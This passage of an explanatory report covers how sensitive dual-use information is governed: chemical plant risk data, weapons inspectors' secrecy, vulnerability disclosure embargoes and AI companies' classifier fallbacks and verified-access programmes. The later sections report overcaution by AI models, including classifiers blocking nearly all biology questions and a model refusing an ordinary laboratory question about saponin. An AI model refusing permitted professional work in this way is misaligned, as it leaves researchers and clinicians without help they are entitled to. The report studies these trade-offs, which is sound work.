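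The monthly limit makes it difficult to compare facilities. Neighbours can learn about their own risk from a single estimate, but thousands of estimates would help an attacker pick the deadliest target, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. The rule also allows state and local officials to tell the public the individual figures, as long as they don't reproduce the restricted sections of the plan or EPA's database. People can enter an address on EPA's website to find out whether an accident could affect it.

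Very few people use the reading rooms. EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* counts 55 rooms and 36 visits between 2022 and 2024. Each visitor signs a statement that they have stayed within the monthly limit. Perhaps hardly anyone wants the estimates, but a trip to a federal office is a lot of trouble for someone who is only curious about a nearby plant. The rooms may protect the data well, but a dozen visitors a year can't put much pressure on companies to prevent accidents.

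The dispute has since spread to an EPA online tool containing less sensitive parts of the plans, such as which chemicals a facility holds. In April 2025 the campaign network Coming Clean (2025) argued for restoring the tool, pointing out that it had never included the worst-case estimates. In May 2026 eighteen Republican state attorneys general asked EPA to remove it because of its value to "nefarious actors" (Borst, 2026, *Red AGs warn Zeldin of chemical facility security risks*). The tool was offline in July 2026 while EPA considered changes to it (EPA, *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*).

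### A security label that lost its law

Another American programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, protected information about how chemical plants defend themselves. From 2007 it required high-risk plants to assess their weaknesses and write security plans. These documents carried the label "Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information" (CVI).

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) required people with this information (CVI) to mark every page, lock it up when they weren't using it, and share it only with others who needed it for specified work. The government could require a background check, and anyone who broke the rules risked a civil penalty. Users also took a training course and applied for a user number. In 2022, 14,252 people applied for one.

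Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years, but an objection stalled the bill in the Senate (Congressional Research Service, *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security*, 2023). The rules are still in the federal code but have no force.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, still protects the documents it received before the lapse. CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection for Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)* (2024) says the agency does this under a different law. CISA still checks that people who ask for old documents are authorised users, and trains those who need access but aren't authorised. It expects companies to keep guarding their own copies, but can no longer enforce the programme's rules. Security plans written since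 the lapse don't qualify for the CVI label, though other schemes may protect them if companies share them with the government.

Companies seem to worry more about vetting their staff than about protecting their documents. Restricting access to a security plan does little good if a company can't find out whether the people with access are on the government's terrorist watchlist, and companies can't search that list themselves. GAO's *Chemical Security*, an audit from September 2026, found that the most serious loss was a process for checking employees and some visitors against the list. CISA's chemical security staff also fell from 214 to 52 in a year.

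### What chemical weapons inspectors keep secret

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that countries obey the 1993 treaty banning these weapons. The treaty publicly lists the chemicals and chemical families that need the closest control, so companies and customs officers know what to look for. Most of the information the OPCW keeps confidential is about particular sites, for example what a factory makes and what inspectors saw there.

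The OPCW labels confidential information "Restricted", "Protected" or "Highly Protected", and the country that supplies the information usually chooses the label. Staff can see it only if they need it for their work. The OPCW must give a country at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see confidential information about that country's sites. Staff also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

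The OPCW's confidentiality rules protect business secrets as well as knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Without them, fewer companies would want foreign inspectors in their factories, and the inspectors would learn less. GISAID's terms encourage sharing in a similar way. But inspectors still remember a production process after their secrecy agreement ends, and the OPCW has no police or courts of its own. After a serious breach, its director-general can waive an employee's legal immunity so that a country can prosecute.

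### A drug-discovery model and 40,000 toxic molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2022) describes a dangerous computational result that four researchers had to decide how to publish. A Swiss government laboratory had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to give a conference talk on how its technology could be misused. The company's AI model proposed new drug molecules and normally steered away from toxic ones. For the talk, its researchers made the model look for toxicity instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known chemical weapons and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic.

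The researchers described in general terms what they had done and how little time it took. They withheld the new molecules and the modified software, and chose not to investigate whether or how anyone could make the molecules. Fabio Urbina told The Verge that they had worried about publishing, but decided to address the problem early because someone hostile might already be thinking about it.

In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data hazard but released the idea hazard. They knew this gave limited protection, because others could try something similar with public data and open-source software. They wrote that they could erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them".

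Some chemists thought the danger was smaller than it sounded. Derek Lowe, who writes a blog for *Science*, wasn't surprised by the result and doubted that new nerve agents would add much to the threat from existing ones. The toxicity figures were also only predictions. Some of the molecules might be harmless or impossible to make, but the researchers couldn't find out without creating the information they wanted to avoid, so critics could still doubt the result.

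Publishing the warning without the molecules was a reasonable choice, although it had a real drawback in giving the idea to people who hadn't thought of it. The idea was simple enough for others to discover. The researchers admitted that they had never considered it in their years of designing drugs, so other developers had probably overlooked it too and couldn't guard against it until somebody told them.

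The paper also recommended that developers let people use such models through an API and provide the code and data only on request. Developers could then ask applicants why they wanted the code and data. They would find the answers harder to judge than a poison specialist does, though, because a chemist looking for a new drug may not yet know which molecules they need.

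## How security researchers time disclosure and share within closed groups

The details of a software flaw can usually be published safely once the program's maker has repaired it and users have installed the repair, because they are then much less useful to an attacker. Security researchers therefore argue mostly about *when* to publish, whereas Collaborations Pharmaceuticals has no obvious date on which it could safely publish its toxic molecules. Until publication, security researchers share the details within closed groups, which have their own rules about who may join.

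### One flaw from report to publication

Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a security flaw reports it privately to the people who can fix it and publishes it later, usually by a deadline. For example, she might find that a popular file-transfer program lets strangers read private files on the server. Her report describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and includes a reproducer, a short piece of code that triggers the problem.

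The maker's engineers run the reproducer to confirm the report. If it triggers the flaw, they look for the same mistake elsewhere in the program, start writing a patch and agree on a publication date with the researcher. During the embargo, the period until that date, only the researcher, the maker and the people they choose to tell are supposed to know about the flaw, though an attacker may have found it independently.

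If the vendor ignores the researcher, she can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* explains that its staff check the report, decide whether to take the case and try to reach the vendor themselves. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also allows them to give early warning to trusted people who could help with the solution, including outside experts, other vendors and operators of critical infrastructure.

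The file-transfer program also comes with many Linux distributions, which are operating systems that different teams assemble from shared parts. If the maker released the patch without warning, those teams would have to rebuild their own versions while attackers studied the flaw. The maker therefore tells them privately a few days ahead. On the agreed day, everyone releases the patch with a notice that gives the flaw a standard CVE number so administrators can track it. The researcher publishes her technical account that day or some weeks later.

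After a patch is released, users still have to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program for clues to the flaw.

### Three deadlines

CERT/CC (2000) announced a 45-day disclosure deadline in October 2000 and still uses it. It publishes on time whether or not a patch exists, but sooner if attackers are already using the flaw and later if the repair requires changing a technical standard. Critics said at the time that attackers needed much less than 45 days. Government Technology quoted Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, as saying the delay "just plays into the hands of the bad guys". CERT/CC replies that 45 days is already difficult for a large organisation to meet, and that announcing flaws nobody is known to be exploiting may not make the public safer.

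Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws in Google's and other companies' products, has changed its disclosure rules several times. In 2020 it tried publishing every flaw after 90 days. In 2021 it added 30 days for users to install the patch if the vendor met the deadline (Willis, 2021). Under that version, described in *90+30 policy*, a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77, and a vendor running slightly late could ask for a 14-day grace period. *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced the end of both extensions on November 13, 2026. The team now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not it has been fixed. It will cut this to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028.

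A private mailing list for Linux distributions and similar systems has the shortest limit. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* allows embargoes of up to 14 days, with less than seven preferred. The limit can be this short because reporters are encouraged to contact the affected program's developers first, so a patch is usually close to ready when they report the flaw to the list.

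| | Clock starts | Limit | If there is still no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | First report, or first attempt to contact the vendor | 45 days | CERT/CC publishes, unless it has agreed another date |
| Project Zero | Report to the vendor | 90 days, falling to 60 and then 30 | Project Zero publishes the technical details |
| Linux distributions list | Message to the list | 14 days | The reporter is expected to post the flaw on a public list |

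In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google introduced the grace period the following month. The team has now dropped the grace period, partly because of its workload. Silvanovich writes that the team finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one. The team will still make rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design.

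Vendors warned Project Zero that suddenly shortening its disclosure deadline could expose users to unpatched flaws. They also warned that engineers might fix flaws reported by Project Zero ahead of more serious ones that came without a deadline, and that a vendor with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero is therefore shortening the deadline in stages.

The Linux list is more relaxed in practice. Openwall (2026) records 139 reports between January and October 2026, with a median embargo of just under a week. At least one embargo exceeded the 14-day limit in nine of those ten months. Some overran by only a few hours, but one flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, took almost 50 days to reach the public list.

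### Does publishing a flaw protect anyone?

Some researchers reject embargoes and publish everything immediately, a practice known as full disclosure. They argue that vendors used to ignore private reports, or threaten the people who sent them, until customers found out. Administrators who know about a flaw can also switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks while they wait for a patch. CERT/CC accepts part of this argument. In its experience, people who see no responsible way to disclose a flaw often feel they have to go public to make the vendor act.

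There is good evidence that vendors release patches faster once a flaw is public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that a vendor's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times after disclosure. Deadlines may have a similar effect. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier, though vendors were probably getting better at releasing updates anyway.

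Publication helps attackers too. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) used records from millions of computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times. But the attacks had already gone on in secret for 312 days on average, so keeping quiet about the flaws hadn't protected the earlier victims. The security company Mandiant found that the average time between a patch and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five in 2023.

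The value of an embargo depends largely on whether someone else will find the flaw before the embargo ends. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) estimated that outsiders discovered about 6% of the flaws in a private collection within a year. Other researchers put the figure at 15 to 20%. Even at the higher rate, most flaws would have stayed private for 90 days, so a researcher could give the vendor that long without much risk, and the deadline gave the vendor a reason to act. For most flaws, this was a better policy than immediate publication or open-ended secrecy, but only while rediscovery was rare.

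### What conferences require

Researchers present many of their most striking findings at conferences, where the date of the talk works as another deadline.

In its recent calls for papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading academic conference, treats 45 to 90 days' notice to vendors before publication as consistent with an author's ethical duties. It reserves longer delays for exceptional cases. Authors may submit a paper before telling the vendor, but the paper must explain what they have done or plan to do about the flaw. An ethics committee can examine papers that worry the reviewers, and the symposium can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

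USENIX Security requires authors to discuss the ethics of their work, including whom it might harm. It also expects them to share their code and data by default, so anyone who wants to withhold a working attack has to justify doing so. Life-science journals face a similar conflict over reproducibility.

These rules became stricter after a dispute over a paper that the IEEE symposium had accepted for 2021. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent deliberately faulty patches to Linux kernel developers, without their consent, to see whether they would notice. A senior developer banned the university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew the paper. Its acceptance suggests that the symposium's reviewers paid more attention to the quality of the research than to how the researchers had treated people.

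Black Hat, a commercial conference, and DEF CON, a larger and less formal hacker convention, leave decisions about disclosure more to the speaker. Their review boards choose talks largely for their technical interest. The boards can ask whether a speaker has told the vendor, but neither conference has required all speakers to give a fixed period of notice. Many speakers give notice anyway, because it is customary in their profession and their employers' lawyers insist on it. The boards also judge talks from proposals, so they are less able to spot a dangerous detail than an academic reviewer who has read the whole paper.

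### Two talks that companies tried to stop

In July 2005 Michael Lynn planned to show an audience at the Black Hat security conference how an attacker could take control of Cisco routers, the machines that direct much of the internet's traffic. Cisco had already released a patch for the flaw he used. His employer, Internet Security Systems, approved the talk, then withdrew it, and people working for Cisco tore his slides out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway, but left out details needed to copy the attack.

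Both companies went to court the same day. Lynn settled the next day and agreed not to discuss the work again. But copies of his slides were soon online, and lawyers' letters to websites hosting them drew more attention to the talk.

The second dispute began in August 2008, when three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to describe weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare cards at DEF CON. The transit authority had met with them only days before the talk, so it had little time to judge the risk or fix anything. It sued, and the day before the talk a federal judge temporarily banned the students from sharing information that could help people travel free.

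The conference had already handed out the slides on CDs. The transit authority had also attached the students' confidential report to its court papers, so the public could read details the students had meant to leave out. Ten days later another judge lifted the ban on the talk, finding that the computer crime law the authority relied on probably didn't cover giving a talk. The students later agreed to help the authority improve its system.

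An injunction can work if a court grants it before a paper is distributed. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded an English court to stop a USENIX Security paper on a chip that prevents thieves from starting a car. The paper had not yet been distributed, and the researchers published it only in 2015, with one sentence removed. The long delay did little for people who already owned the cars.

A voluntary delay had a better outcome. In 2009 Barnaby Jack's employer withdrew his Black Hat talk on cash machines after a manufacturer objected. Jack gave the talk a year later, after manufacturers had had time to work on fixes, and made two machines dispense banknotes on stage.

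### Getting into a closed group

The Linux distributions list has unusually detailed public admission rules. A distribution must have users outside its organisation and at least a year's public record of fixing security flaws, normally within ten days of their becoming public. A team that takes months to release a patch would gain little from a week's warning, and including it would increase the risk of a leak. Members must also help run the list.

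Someone must vouch for at least one person on the applicant's team. The person vouching can be an existing member, or someone who has been active on the related public list for years and has no connection with the applicant. The team member they vouch for can then vouch for colleagues. Members and outsiders discuss applications in public, so anyone can object.

A person who vouches for a colleague may know things that a records search would miss, such as whether the colleague can keep a secret under pressure. But vouching favours people who already have friends in the field. A capable developer in a country with few members could have trouble finding a sponsor. Carter and Butchello's interviewees had a similar worry about scientists without well-known colleagues.

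Applications can also lead to arguments about which kinds of organisation can keep a secret. When the company CIQ applied in 2023 on behalf of a security team for Rocky Linux, one participant argued that no community project could respect an embargo without some private controls (quoted in Linderud, 2023, *linux-distros list membership application*). Many distributions are community projects that do most of their work in public, so excluding them all from the list would leave their users unprotected.

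Job changes complicate membership of the linux-distros list, because membership belongs to a distribution but messages go to individuals. In *linux-distros membership adjustment/vouching*, Solar Designer (2020) replied to a longstanding member whose work had moved from Ubuntu's security team to Chrome OS's while he stayed subscribed at his old address. The list depended on a member raising the matter, whereas a researcher with controlled data from NIH has to close the project when changing employer.

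Members may use what they learn only to fix the flaw for their users or, in rare cases, to protect their distribution's most important systems. They can tell a teammate who needs to know for one of those purposes, if the teammate accepts the same terms. Anyone who leaks information must tell the list immediately, investigate, and explain how they will prevent another leak.

Other groups share evidence of attacks. In 1998 President Clinton encouraged each important industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre. When criminals attack a bank, it can send the financial centre the addresses and files they used, and the centre can warn other banks without naming the victim. These centres mostly check that an applicant belongs to the industry. Members need to trust that a report won't be used against them. The body that runs the electricity centre also enforces security standards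 for power companies, so it keeps the centre's information away from its enforcement staff.

Antivirus companies have exchanged samples of malicious software since the early 1990s, at first mostly between people who knew each other. The best-known exchange today is VirusTotal, which Google owns. Anyone can upload a suspicious file and see whether dozens of antivirus programs flag it, but only approved paying customers can download other people's files. That restriction doesn't stop attackers from uploading new malware to check whether it would be detected. Like the Linux list, VirusTotal also had members who took information and gave nothing back. In 2016 it stopped supplying antivirus results to security companies that didn't contribute a scanner of their own.

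### The four TLP labels

A group also has to tell its members how far they may pass on each piece of information. Most use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of colour labels that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams maintains:

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only, such as the people in a meeting.
- **TLP:AMBER** allows recipients to tell people who need to know in their own organisation and among its clients. A stricter version, TLP:AMBER+STRICT, excludes the clients.
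- **TLP:GREEN** allows sharing with the wider security community, but not in public.
- **TLP:CLEAR** allows sharing with anyone. Until 2022 this label was called TLP:WHITE.

The Linux list treats its messages as amber, with two further restrictions. Members may not tell the rest of their own organisation, and they may not install a fix for a customer, even without explaining it, because the customer might work out what it was for.

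A TLP label has no legal force of its own, unlike the CVI label that once protected chemical plants' security plans. Someone who forwards an amber report may have broken a contract or a group's rules, but the main penalty is that the source stops sharing with them, and perhaps that the group expels them.

That is a serious threat to a security company whose customers expect early warnings, but it matters much less to someone who is about to leave the profession or who answers to a government. The source also has to find out who leaked, which is hard when dozens of organisations received the same message and an attacker could have found the flaw independently.

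### How a suspected leak changed Microsoft's programme

Microsoft has run a closed group for security vendors, the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), since 2008. It gives antivirus and firewall companies technical details of flaws in Windows and other Microsoft products shortly before the monthly patches come out. The most trusted members have had several days' notice and others about one day. Members use the time to write rules that detect attacks, so customers have some protection before they install the patch.

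In 2012 Microsoft traced the leak of an attack program to one member of its closed sharing group, a Chinese firewall company, and expelled it. Because Microsoft could identify the leaker, the other members could continue as before.

A more difficult case began in May 2025, when a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, at a contest. According to Dustin Childs, whose organisation ran the contest, Microsoft warned MAPP members on June 24, July 3 and July 7. Attacks began on July 7, a day before Microsoft released patches. The patches were incomplete, and by late July hackers had broken into hundreds of organisations, including the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed groups linked to China for some of the attacks.

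The timing made a leak from MAPP plausible, and Microsoft investigated, but the company hasn't publicly established that one occurred. Someone could instead have worked out the flaw from what was known about the contest, or found it independently.

Microsoft changed the rules anyway. In August it told Bloomberg that companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government would no longer receive code demonstrating an attack, only a general written description when the patch came out. China has required such reports within 48 hours since 2021, so a company there could keep every promise it had made to Microsoft and still have to give the details to the authorities.

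This is a reasonable response to a conflict between a membership agreement and a national law, because even the most careful vetting can't remove a company's legal duties. But it treats trustworthy and untrustworthy companies the same, as NIH's ban on certain countries does. The companies' Chinese customers also lose their head start against criminals with no ties to any government.

### AI and the 2026 patching backlog

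In spring 2026 Hyunwoo Kim found a serious flaw in the Linux kernel. He explained its importance to a closed list and posted the patch publicly without comment, hoping nobody would notice the flaw until users had updated. jefftk (2026) recounts in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* that another researcher independently reported the flaw nine hours after Kim did. Someone else recognised what the patch was for and announced the flaw. Openwall's records include what appears to be the same flaw, with an embargo that was planned for five days and lasted about four hours.

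jefftk also checked whether AI could recognise such a patch. Three models all identified it as a security fix from its full public record. When they saw only the changed lines of code, one was sure, one thought it probable and one thought it improbable. This was a single trial per model with no ordinary patches for comparison, so it shows only that the method can work. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument from Anil Madhavapeddy, who thinks AI agents can turn public clues into working attacks before an embargo has done its job.

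Organisations that publish flaws agree that embargoes should be shorter, but disagree about the details. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports in January 2027. The company has seen more cases of different people finding the same flaw. It will still wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full details. Silvanovich considers such a wait pointless, because attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. She also rejects deadlines based on severity, since an attacker is just as likely to find a minor flaw as a major one. That may be true, but a vendor that can't fix everything in 30 days still has to decide what to fix first.

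*Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a new guide under which people who find a flaw with AI send the patch through the ordinary public process straight away. They send the reproducer privately to the developers and keep details of any attack out of the public description. According to the guide, an embargo would protect nobody because several researchers tend to report such flaws at once, "often on the same day".

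GNOME (2026), which makes a desktop for Linux, cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30. Most of its developers who fixed a flaw during the embargo did so in the first month, so they rarely used the remaining time. GNOME decided against immediate disclosure, which it called "pretty extreme" and unkind to developers who might feel pressed to fix the flaw urgently. CPANSec, which handles flaws in software written in Perl, cut its usual delay before disclosure from 28 days to 14. Developers can ask for more time, but some were still unhappy with the change.

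All these deadlines depend on somebody being available to write the patch. Many open-source programs have only a few volunteers. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates reports for several large projects, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports. Patches have lagged far behind Anthropic's reports. By May 22, the company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one roughly tripled to 4,458.

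Before that queue, possible flaws wait for people to review them. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) put the number of possible flaws at more than 29,000 in October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts every separate crash or suspected flaw as a candidate before anyone has checked it, so the larger figure is a poor measure of how many real flaws there are.

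VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. It counted 37,966 findings in November, of which Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 as fixed. The company's dashboard, which counts more broadly, showed 629 patches. Another 1,654 findings were duplicates. Since September, the ledger had gained 15 fixes, while findings had grown by almost 12,000.

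The quality of the reports seems to depend on whether a person has checked them. In June, CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported that independent reviewers had confirmed more than 90% of 1,752 findings that Anthropic's model rated as serious. But Anthropic also offers a scanning service that sends developers findings no human has reviewed. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 such reports didn't describe vulnerabilities. Unreviewed reports reach developers sooner, but developers who are already short of time then have to check them.

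Organisations with paid engineers have coped better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser after testing it with the same model. Mozilla and the other companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, could fix flaws with their own staff. At first they had to keep their findings inside the programme, but *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that they may now share them with regulators, open-source developers and others. The old rule limited leaks, but it also stopped members from warning outsiders who used the same software.

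The surge in disclosed flaws extends well beyond one company. Epoch AI counted about 1,300 serious flaws from 21 major organisations in June, roughly three and a half times the previous monthly record. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in its July release. Many disclosed flaws already have a patch, which is good news, but administrators have to install all those patches, and a hurried patch can break something else. A series of outages in November raised that worry. The US director of national intelligence linked the National Security Agency's outage to patching, though the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected.

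Bringing more helpers into an embargo can make it work, provided they keep the secret. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. One company found one of the flaws with OpenAI's help, and another found both independently. Over two months, before the flaws became public, PHP's developers wrote patches and security companies prepared ways to block attacks. OpenAI has based a five-stage plan on this experience. Under the plan, a program's developers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

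Few flaws will get two months of attention from a coalition. Some of Anthropic's serious reports have already passed its 90-day deadline, and it is giving those developers another 30 days before it publishes. A company facing that deadline can move engineers from other work, but a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings can't. Publishing a flaw in that volunteer's program would leave users exposed without producing a patch.

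## How AI companies restrict answers and admit verified professionals

Anthropic found many of those software flaws with an AI model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. It and its rival OpenAI now sell such models in similar ways. Most customers get strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, but professionals can ask for looser ones if they let the company check who they are and what they do.

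### What happens when a classifier fires

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safeguard on Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. If a safety classifier detects a request in a restricted area of biology or a harmful answer, Claude Opus 5, a model with weaker biological abilities, answers the request instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

A fallback is milder than a refusal because the user still gets an answer, but people with difficult questions lose more by using a weaker model. At launch, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8, according to the health-industry publisher HLTH (2026). By August it was Opus 5, so some biologists were probably getting better help without any change to the classifier.

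Anthropic trains the classifier on examples that follow a written set of rules, which it calls a constitution, about what to allow and what to restrict. The company deliberately adds what it calls a safety margin, making the classifier a little stricter than the danger requires, so it blocks some requests that are "very likely benign". A wider margin catches more people who disguise a dangerous request as homework, but it also sends more real homework to the weaker model.

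### Almost all biology blocked at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 with a very wide safety margin, using classifiers that blocked almost all biology questions. Its tests had indicated that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company concluded that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't get anywhere else.

Anthropic could have held the model back until it had a better classifier, but it estimated that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The delay would have affected programmers and lawyers as well as biologists, and postponed Anthropic's revenue from all of them.

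A narrower block was hard to design because useful and harmful work in biology can look alike. Anthropic's examples are live vaccines, which require growing the pathogen they protect against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating toxic components of snake venom. It also cites an American intelligence assessment that several governments probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. A scientist in one of those programmes would know how to make a dangerous request sound like ordinary research.

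AI researchers objected as soon as they learned that questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity would go to an older model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Anthropic let a few selected biologists avoid this by using Claude Mythos 5, which HLTH says has the same underlying architecture as Fable 5 but with some safeguards relaxed.

Blocking too much was a reasonable way to start, since Anthropic could loosen a classifier at any time but couldn't take back dangerous help. It was less reasonable as a long-term arrangement, because nearly all of the burden fell on biologists, most of whom had no way to ask for an exception.

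### What the 85% reduction measures

Over the next few weeks Anthropic rewrote the constitution to allow more harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier. On August 7 it announced that in its own tests, biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. People asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology would see far fewer fallbacks, and doctors and nurses would get more help with clinical tasks.

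The 85% figure compares how often the system switched models before and after the change. It doesn't measure the share of biology questions that Fable 5 now answers, or how many of the remaining fallbacks are mistakes. As an invented example, suppose the old classifier rerouted 1,000 questions in a day, 900 about everyday health and 100 about professional virology. An 85% reduction would leave 150 fallbacks. If the new classifier still rerouted every virology question, the virologists would have gained nothing, and their questions would make up two thirds of the fallbacks.

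That is roughly what Anthropic intended. It checked that the new classifier would still generally flag harmful requests and dual-use research, in which it includes virology, toxicology and molecular design. In August it conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Anthropic also uses "false positive" more narrowly than a professional might, to mean that the classifier fired on a topic outside the restricted area. If Fable 5 reroutes a question about a poison from a toxicologist who needs the answer to treat a patient, the classifier has worked as designed, so eliminating false positives would not help that toxicologist.

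### What later models changed

Professional credentials alone didn't lift the block. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers at universities and nonprofit institutes. The head of each laboratory first had to pass a verification check. Biologists and chemists in those laboratories were still limited to Opus models, because Fable would continue to block professional work in biology and drug development.

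In September the Opus models became stricter too. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, describes a test with a question about saponin. Laboratories use this soap-like substance to break open human cells in a patient's sample so that the pathogen's DNA is easier to find. The new Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. According to an accompanying message, it was more capable than earlier Opus models and had "stronger safeguards as a result".

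The older Opus 5 answered the question, as did all four open-weight models in the test, which people can download and run. A molecular biologist scored the best answers from two of the open-weight models at 85% and Opus 5's answer at 75%.

This one question illustrates a problem with using a weaker model as the fallback, though it can't show how often Opus 5.5 refuses legitimate work. Each new generation of the weaker model is more capable, and eventually it needs strict safeguards of its own. A biologist then has to use an older model, go to another company or apply for special access.

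Security professionals have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 "block most cyber work". Customers can still use these models to review code, repair known flaws and sort through security alerts. They are more likely to be blocked when they try to confirm that an attack on a flaw works, which many professionals do routinely.

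### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched a programme for such people on February 5, 2026, together with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The company had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and had added automated monitors for suspicious activity. It expected both measures to interfere with some legitimate work.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request like "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a developer who wants to repair a program or from someone planning to break into it. OpenAI therefore based access partly on the user's identity and how far it trusted them. Researchers and teams that needed an even more capable or permissive model could express interest in a second, invitation-only programme.

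A user who has proved their identity could still lie about whose code it is, but they have more to lose by lying, and OpenAI has a better chance of tracing them afterwards.

Trusted users must still follow the company's ordinary policies, which forbid using the models to steal data, create or release malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. The credits could help volunteer developers who pass every check but cannot afford the model.

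OpenAI's main reason for acting quickly was that other companies would soon release models with similar abilities, including open-weight ones. It wanted defenders to have such tools first. Embargoes on software flaws follow the same reasoning.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On April 7 it gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had not released publicly. They included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Anthropic wanted the organisations that secure the most important software to have time to find and fix flaws before criminals got a comparable model.

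About 50 organisations took part in Project Glasswing at first. On June 2 Anthropic added 150 more, including some that provide power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the new members came from 15 countries, but that Anthropic wouldn't name them.

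*Expanding Project Glasswing* explains why Anthropic couldn't release the model to everyone with safeguards attached. The safeguards would have to stop misuse without stopping defenders, and as far as Anthropic knew, no AI developer had yet built any that were good enough. Anthropic restricted access to the model because it couldn't reliably control how people used it.

A week later it announced Fable 5, which took the opposite approach. Anybody could buy access, but the model's classifiers blocked dual-use security work. This was safer than releasing Mythos to the public, but it didn't help a hospital security team that needed to do dual-use work and wasn't in Glasswing.

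### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program fills much of that gap. It began with a single level of access to Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 6, 2026, it has had three tiers, all of which also include Mythos models. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), sets out the terms.

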